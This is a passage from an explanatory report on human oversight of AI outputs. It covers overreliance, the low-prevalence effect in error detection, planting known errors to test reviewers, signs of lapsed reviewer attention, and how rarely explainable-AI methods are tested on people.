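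An organisation should also compare these results with how well the AI does alone and how well its overseers do alone. Schlicker and colleagues suggest counting oversight as successful if the person and the AI together either do better than the AI alone or do no worse than the person alone. The first standard is too easy to meet when the AI is bad. In the final block of the experiment, the physicians did better than an AI that was always wrong, but worse than they would have done without it. In the first block, they did worse than the AI alone.

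The same experiment suggests that a remedy that works in one setting may not work in another. Forcing people to think first had reduced overreliance in the meal experiment, but in the last block of heart sounds, physicians who had to classify first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

### Fifty errors in a thousand outputs

Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong. The catch rates and reading times below come from Zhou and colleagues' experiment, but the 10% false-alarm rate is invented.

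| | Plain text | Graph |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught (out of 50) | about 37 | about 43 |
| Wrong outputs missed | about 13 | about 7 |
| Right outputs rejected (out of 950) | 95 | 95 |
| Reading time | about 18 hours | about 16 hours |

The graph prevents six errors and saves two hours, although the difference in time could easily be due to chance. With either display, most of the outputs the reviewer rejects are fine. With the graph, 95 of about 138 rejected outputs are fine. If each needless rejection takes five minutes to sort out, the 95 take nearly eight hours, or half as long as the reading.

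The false-alarm rate here is invented because only one solution in ten was right, so the experiment barely measured it. The published percentages also include that right solution, so they only approximate the share of errors caught. The real false-alarm rate could change the verdict. If the graph made people more suspicious, so that they rejected 10% of right outputs with it and 5% with plain text, they would catch six more errors with the graph but also reject about 48 more right outputs. A hospital might accept that for drug doses, but a shop probably wouldn't for product descriptions.

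### When errors are rare

Catch rates from an experiment where most items are faulty may not hold at work, where most are fine. The best evidence comes from studies in which people search images for something rare, such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, by Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

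*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. The analysis separated sensitivity, which is how well people can tell a target from everything else, from how much evidence they want before they report one. When targets became rare, sensitivity did not reliably change, but people wanted more evidence, so they missed more targets and usually raised fewer false alarms. The data did not show a smaller effect for professional radiologists and security officers than for novices.

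The usual formula for sensitivity is

*d*′ = *z*(share of wrong outputs caught) − *z*(share of right outputs rejected)

where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For the reviewer with the graph, *d*′ = 1.06 − (−1.28) = 2.34. Suppose the same reviewer expects few errors and rejects only 2% of right outputs. If *d*′ stays at 2.34, the share of errors caught falls to 61.4%, because 0.29 − (−2.05) is also 2.34. The reviewer now rejects 19 right outputs instead of 95, but misses about 19 errors instead of seven, with the same display and the same skill.

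The real shift might be smaller. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, and overseers seldom get that feedback. Small studies also reported the largest shifts, which suggests that journals may have favoured striking results. Some experiments even found the opposite effect. People who sorted items into categories without feedback began to count more borderline cases as members of a category when it became rare. A reviewer of AI outputs might likewise start to treat trivial flaws as errors.

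Judging an argument also differs from searching a picture. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* connects this work with older research on vigilance, in which people were also more likely to miss signals that were rare. Those signals were brief, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. An agent's scrolling log is more like the brief signals, while a finished report is more like the scan.

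All this makes it hard to predict an overseer's catch rate from a laboratory result, and testing at the real error rate takes a long time. If one output in 200 is wrong, a test needs 10,000 outputs to include 50 errors. Reading them at one minute each would take about 167 hours.

### Planting errors in real work

An organisation can get results sooner by planting known errors among the real outputs. Mitchell and colleagues call these canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses them could take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Airports already use a similar system. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes how it projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners at once when they have spotted one. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must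 take remedial training.

Planted targets may also help people find real ones. Becker and colleagues had students look for a letter T among L's, with a T in only 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with known T's into 250 real displays, and gave feedback on the extra ones, students found more of the real T's without raising more false alarms. In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they got better at finding T's but no better at finding O's. In a later experiment, four fifths of the planted targets were of one kind, and eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling that kind.

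An organisation that plants only wrong doses may get reviewers who are good at spotting wrong doses but no better at noticing a forgotten allergy. It can plant a wider variety of errors, but not kinds that nobody has thought of.

Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies for missed targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that screening with inserted test cases detected no more than having two people screen the images.

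Planting errors can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. If five of 1,000 outputs are wrong and a manager adds 50 planted errors, the share of wrong outputs rises from 0.5% to about 5%. Reviewers who notice the increase may look harder, so their results may hold only while the planting continues. But a manager who plants very few errors learns little about any one reviewer. A reviewer who catches eight out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 45% to 97%. The system also has to withdraw every planted error that a reviewer misses before anybody acts on it.

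### Signs of lapsed attention

Mitchell and colleagues also propose watching how overseers behave. Attention may be slipping if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if overseers spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work. It may also be slipping if they override the agent less often over time, or stop asking for more information when the stakes rise.

Each of these signs has an innocent explanation. Reviewers get faster with practice, and they should override an agent less often if it improves. Planting a known number of errors can help distinguish these explanations from a failure of supervision. If overrides fall but reviewers still catch the planted errors, the agent has probably improved.

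A user can be active without paying attention. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that a long exchange with an AI could be mindless if the user only ever typed things like "this did not work, fix this". But someone who clicks on nothing for two minutes may be reading carefully.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge people's performance. They also cite Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people treat it as a target. Reviewers who know that short reviews count against them can leave a page open without reading it, and reviewers with an override quota can reject a few harmless outputs to meet it. Planted errors are harder to game, unless people learn to recognise them.

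### How often researchers test explanations on people

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their method on people.

The true share is almost certainly higher. The search terms did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such a test, and a paper can report an experiment without mentioning it in the abstract. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the figure to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five included tests with users.

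A more recent count falls between these figures. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model. The counts were made with a language model, whose answers matched the researchers' on 88% of a sample of only 25. The survey also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

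Existing tests are often weak. Suh and colleagues found that many measured little more than whether people thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation. Many used students in place of the pilots or doctors who were supposed to benefit, and some relied on two or three experts. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025) reviewed 121 user studies, of which 81 had fewer than 100 participants and 35 reported using experts in the subject. These counts don't show how many studies used real work, since experts can also take part in artificial exercises.

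Practitioners seem to test no more than researchers do. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods in a project, and only four had run a user study. About three quarters said the explanations had helped at least moderately, but 44% said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good.
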